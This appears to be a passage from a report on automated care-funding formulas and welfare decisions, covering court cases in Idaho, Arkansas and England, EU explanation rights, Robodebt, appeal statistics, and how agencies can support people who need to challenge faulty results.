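The manual process has to work on the day the software is stopped, but staff lose practice at a task that software has done for two years. The home could run one shift every three months without the software, on paper if necessary, and record what goes wrong. New employees should take part, since they may never have done the rounds without it.

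A national funding system is much harder to stop. Australia makes more than 200,000 aged care assessments a year, or about 770 each working day. If working out each level by hand took half an hour, the department would need about 50 people working on this full-time. Delegates could not reproduce the levels without the whole formula, including its regression equations. If they didn't have it, the department would need legal authority to set provisional levels. The department would also need a list of everyone the faulty version had already assessed, because switching the software off does not correct their funding.

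## Notice, reasons and appeal for the person affected

After a faulty system is switched off, someone still has to reopen each of its decisions to restore the hours of care it cut. The person receiving too little care is often the first to know that the decision about her was wrong. To challenge it, she has to know that software was involved, find out which answer or rule lowered her result, and reach someone who can change the decision before she comes to harm. In cases about care formulas, courts in the United States and England have worked out much of what this requires.

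### Idaho's unexplained budgets

In 2011 Idaho cut the home care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes. Their complaint alleged cuts of up to 42 per cent without explanation, Courthouse News reports. The state health department called its reasons "trade secrets", according to the *K.W. v. Armstrong* case page of ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them.

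The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the formula worked. An assessor visited the person, ticked boxes on a form about six pages long and typed the answers into a program. The program started with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. After further adjustments, the program put the total into a letter.

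The department started with 3,512 participants' records to build the formula, but its software could use only 733. Many of the others were incomplete or plainly wrong, including one with a budget of $24 million. Staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants an inadequate budget, but nobody had checked the actual number.

A formula with that many expected errors needs a good appeal process, and Idaho's was poor. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, which nobody had defined in writing. People whose requests she refused did not learn why. A hearing officer could send the case back to staff but could not change the budget. Participants could look at their answers in the assessment booklet, but the department would not let them use the booklet as evidence at the hearing because a publisher held the copyright. A man who spotted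 an addition error in his scores therefore could not prove it.

The judge held that the unreliable formula arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He ordered the department to plan how it would improve and regularly test the formula, define "health and safety", and let people use the booklet in appeals. Before confirming a cut, the department also had to make sure that a competent person had committed to helping the participant.

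He also rejected the department's third draft of its budget notice. It let an assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" that a man now dressed himself, without explaining how she had verified it. If she relied on a remark by one of his carers, the man needed to know that so he could dispute it. This is a useful standard for any care formula that depends on an interview, because it requires the evidence for a changed answer as well as the answer. The court later declared in its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) that participants could inspect and copy the department's methods for setting budgets.

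The state settled and agreed to replace the formula, aiming to finish within two years. It chose another commercial assessment, whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual from them even during appeals "defies logic" (ACLU of Idaho, 2023). The publisher stopped working with the state. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) found the department in contempt for missing its June 2022 deadline, although the judge accepted that it had made serious efforts. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the department as back to "square one".

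The case has protected people's care much better than it has fixed the formula. Until the state has a new system, participants can keep their older budgets if those are higher. But the legislature has since cut the rates the state pays their care providers. Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that some lawmakers argued part of the earlier increase was meant for the new system, which never arrived. Before choosing the assessment, the department could have asked its publisher whether participants could see the manual, which would have avoided some of the delay.

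### Arkansas's home care hours

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled and older people received through Medicaid. From January 2016, a nurse still assessed each person, but an algorithm used the answers to 286 questions to place the person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The nurse could not change a person's tier, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

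By May, 47 per cent of people had lost hours and 43 per cent had gained them. Some of the gains may have corrected awards that nurses had set too low, so the totals cannot show whether the algorithm was worse overall. But the cuts clearly harmed some people. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she went without food because she could not prepare meals, and that she had to stay in soiled clothing.

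A month before the change, the state's human services department wrote to people in the program to say that the program was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". Neither the letter nor the department's public notice of the new rules mentioned the algorithm. Someone who read the letter had no reason to prepare for a cut or to comment on the rule before it took effect.

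The first successful challenge concerned the notices to individuals. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had advanced dementia, had lost 11 of her 46 weekly hours. A federal judge found that the department had not given adequate notice of the new way of setting hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Jones, Bradley Ledgerwood and five others then sued in the state courts over the public notice. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected their hours. It did not require them to use the department's appeals first, because those appeals would have been futile and the harm would have continued in the meantime.

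In May 2018 a judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted the rule. The department proposed an emergency rule, and legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). A properly adopted new rule took effect that October, and the judge lifted the ban, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

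The Arkansas plaintiffs won because the department had not told the public what it was doing. The department could fix that without showing that any tier gave people enough care. It might have struggled to show this because it had admitted losing the data behind each tier's hours, according to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas guide for people in the program. An agency that has lost the basis for its figures cannot fully explain them, even in a clearly written letter.

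The department introduced a different system in 2019, which ended one woman's care and cut two other people's by about 30 per cent. All three appealed immediately and asked to keep their care while they waited, as the Constitution entitled them to do, but the department made the cuts anyway. For several months they skipped meals and baths. Legal Aid of Arkansas had told the department about this problem at least 18 times since 2016, according to its *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). A federal appeals court let them sue the officials personally, and the case settled for $460,000. The department also had to train staff, change its notices, and give people longer to appeal and keep their care.

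American courts do not object to formulas as such. In 2018 a federal judge let West Virginia use a new system for the people who had sued over its old one. The new system set individual budgets using transparent standards and let people challenge errors in the calculation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*.

### The English cases on points and budgets

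The English courts dealt with similar formulas earlier and mostly approved them, with conditions. In *R (Savva) v Kensington and Chelsea* (2010), a London council had converted an older woman's assessed needs into points and the points into money. The Court of Appeal accepted this as a starting point, provided the council then checked whether the sum would pay for the care she needed. But the council had not adequately explained the figure. The judges thought a list of the services she needed, the time allowed for each and the assumed hourly cost would be enough in many cases.

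A short list of the time allowed for each task would help the person affected check the decision. If it allows 20 minutes for a shower that takes her 45, she can point to the mistake without understanding the points system. If the letter gives only her score and the weekly sum, she has to guess which part is wrong.

The Supreme Court took the same approach in *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* in 2012. KM was a young man who was born without eyes and had serious learning disabilities. The council used a points-based formula, with a second calculation for people with unusually high needs, and offered him about £85,000 a year. An independent social worker thought he needed much more. The court held that after reaching an indicative figure, a council must cost the person's services in reasonable detail to judge whether the figure is too high, too low or about right.

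KM still lost, because the court decided that the sum was rational and that the council had explained it adequately by the end of the case, although it criticised the council's early explanations. A right to reasons therefore does not guarantee a larger budget, and KM had to go to court to get a proper explanation of his. The Care Act and its guidance later built on this approach. Under *Savva* and *KM*, the human check comes before the final decision, which is better for clients than Idaho's arrangement, in which they had to plan their care within a fixed budget and then appeal.

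### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025 the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that someone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the credit agency would not properly explain her score. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The agency might instead tell her how different data would have changed the result.

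For a care formula, such an explanation could read, "Your assessor recorded that you need no help at night. If you needed help twice a night, you would receive 21 hours a week instead of 14." The woman or her daughter can immediately check whether the assessor's record is correct. They cannot tell from this whether 21 hours would be enough, or whether the formula is fair to people who need help at night. An outside expert needs the whole formula to answer those questions, so the rules still need to be published even if the client gets a good explanation.

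The credit agency had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company that does so must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. This is a sensible compromise for commercial care formulas. The Idaho judge similarly suggested releasing only the relevant pages of the booklet, under a protective order.

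Australia is starting with a much weaker duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making such a decision. The policy must describe the kinds of information the program uses and the kinds of decisions it makes or contributes to. The duty covers fixed rules as well as AI, so it could apply to an aged care provider that uses a points formula to rank its waiting list.

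But the provider only has to publish a general description. It does not have to tell a woman that the formula put her fortieth in the queue, explain why, or let her ask for a person to review her case. The disclosure is more useful to journalists, advocates and regulators, who can compare policies and ask questions. A provider could help her far more by adding two sentences about the software to the letter with her result.

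### Agencies that do not check

Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, shows what can happen when an agency expects the person affected to prove the computer wrong. The scheme took someone's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other 13. The scheme would treat him as earning $500 every fortnight, so he would seem to have hidden income while unemployed. He would then have to find old payslips to disprove a debt that the agency had never properly established.

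Some people appealed and won. Tribunal members repeatedly found that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the department did not appeal these rulings and kept using the method. An appeal can therefore correct one person's result and leave the same error in thousands of others. An agency that loses a case about a formula should search its records for everyone else affected by the same fault.

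The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 wanted people affected by automated decisions to have a clear route to review. It recommended that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works, and that they make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It separately recommended a body to monitor and audit the technical aspects of automated decisions, as well as their fairness and usability.

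The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's findings about the home care algorithm show that progress since then has been slow. The Ombudsman already does some of the work of an auditing body but can only recommend changes.

His office had described a similar failure in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), about a visa holder it calls Mr D. One part of a tribunal had ruled in his favour and sent his protection visa application back to the Department of Home Affairs. Another part then found that it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with the case. The department recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason, and its system automatically and unlawfully cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay and work while he waited.

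Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told him to apply for a new visa without checking the decision, then rejected two applications before a third succeeded. It also told him that it could not review a decision once made and that he should stop making new complaints about the matter. His employer had suspended him, and his family had no income for more than two months.

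Although this case did not involve care, the same thing could easily happen to an older person whose record wrongly shows that she has moved into a nursing home. Mr D reached several people, and the department already held everything it needed to see the mistake, but nobody treated his complaint as a reason to open the file. The department agreed to all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, which included apologising, telling Mr D how to claim compensation, and reviewing its safeguards and why the correction took so long.

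A care organisation could avoid this with a simple rule for complaints. If someone gives a specific reason to think an automated result is wrong, a member of staff checks the result against the original documents before replying, and asks the person to apply again only if information is really missing.

### What appeal figures show

KFF's analysis of 2024 data found that Medicare Advantage plans wholly or partly refused about 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the ones they reconsidered.

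Appeals are well worth making because most succeed, but few people make them. Out of every 100 refusals, patients or doctors appealed between 11 and 12, and the plans reversed about nine of these. The other 88 or so stood without further review. Some of those patients will have accepted a correct refusal. Others may have been too ill to appeal, paid for the care themselves or gone without it.

It is tempting to conclude that four in five refusals are wrong, but the figures do not support this. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the remaining refusals that are wrong. If every successful appeal corrects an error and every failed one was rightly refused, the share of all refusals that are wrong is

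*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

With the 2024 figures, this is 9.3 per cent plus 88.5 per cent of *u*. If all the unappealed refusals were correct, about 9 per cent of all refusals would be wrong. If a fifth of the unappealed refusals were wrong, the total would be 27 per cent, and if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would be 81 per cent. Appeal figures cannot be used to determine which of these is right, because nobody reviewed the unappealed refusals. The figures also contain no information about wrong approvals.

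People probably appeal their strongest cases, which would make *u* lower than *r*. Some reversals also follow new evidence from the doctor, so the first decision may have been reasonable given what was on file at the time. Independent reviewers can estimate how many refusals were wrong by examining a random sample. The health department's inspector general did this for refusals from June 2019 and found that 13 per cent of them met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rate on appeal, though it comes from an earlier year. It still means that many people did not get care they were entitled to.

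Idaho's figures differ in the same way. Before the state ended human reconsideration, staff raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered but estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of all budgets were inadequate. Both figures could be right. For example, if 150 of 1,000 budgets were too low and 200 people asked for reconsideration, staff could raise 124 of those 200 budgets, or 62 per cent, and still leave 26 people with too little.

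A high reversal rate shows that first decisions in contested cases are unreliable. A plan that reverses four in five of these decisions could probably save patients some time by asking for the missing evidence before it refuses.

### Keeping care during an appeal

If Louella Jones had lost 21 hours of help a week during a three-month appeal, she would have missed about 270 hours, even if she had won. This is the best argument for keeping care at its old level during an appeal, at least when an agency wants to cut care that a person already receives.

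Continuing care during an appeal costs money when the cut turns out to be right, and it may encourage weak appeals. Medicaid partly addresses this by letting states recover the cost of the extra care from people who lose, but that may also deter people who have a strong case but no savings. An agency that wants people to report errors would do better to waive recovery unless the appeal was dishonest, and to reduce the cost for everyone by deciding appeals quickly.

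Continuing existing care during a review does not help new applicants whose first classification is too low. This affects many people in Australia's home care system, and a formal review can take longer than they can safely wait. An equivalent protection for them would be a temporary increase in care when a clinician certifies an immediate risk, for example because a man cannot get to the toilet at night without falling.

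### When the person cannot appeal alone

Most appeal systems assume that the person can read a letter, notice a mistake and meet a deadline, which someone with dementia may be unable to do. In Idaho, almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 of them also did not live with a close relative. A program manager replied "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked how the department made sure that such people's appeals were filed.

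A service coordinator who had helped with appeals told the court that none of her clients could manage one without help. The hearing usually took two to four hours, after many hours of collecting documents and preparing witnesses. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare did not specifically pay anyone for this work, so people depended on a volunteer. The state later promised to train and pay representatives, according to the department's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

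The Idaho judge's solution is the most convincing in these cases because it required the department to find a committed helper before confirming a cut. A leaflet with an advocacy service's telephone number is much less useful to someone who cannot remember receiving it. The English duty to provide an advocate during care planning is similar but covers fewer people.

Australia's Aged Care Act lets an older person have registered supporters, who can receive information and help her make and communicate decisions. Supporters do not normally decide for her, and her wishes may differ from her family's. A daughter might push for more hours of care when her mother would rather have fewer strangers in the house. An advocate should therefore ask the mother what the low result stops her from doing, using concrete questions about meals, washing or going out, even if she cannot discuss funding levels.

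Care providers are often the first to notice that someone has too little help, and they can supply good evidence, such as records of missed meals. They also earn more if the appeal succeeds, so they should not be the person's only representative. The agency can make appealing easier for everyone by sending the result to the person's supporter on the same day, accepting appeals by telephone, and ringing anyone with known memory problems before cutting their care. The caller should have the assessment open and be able to put the cut on hold during the call.
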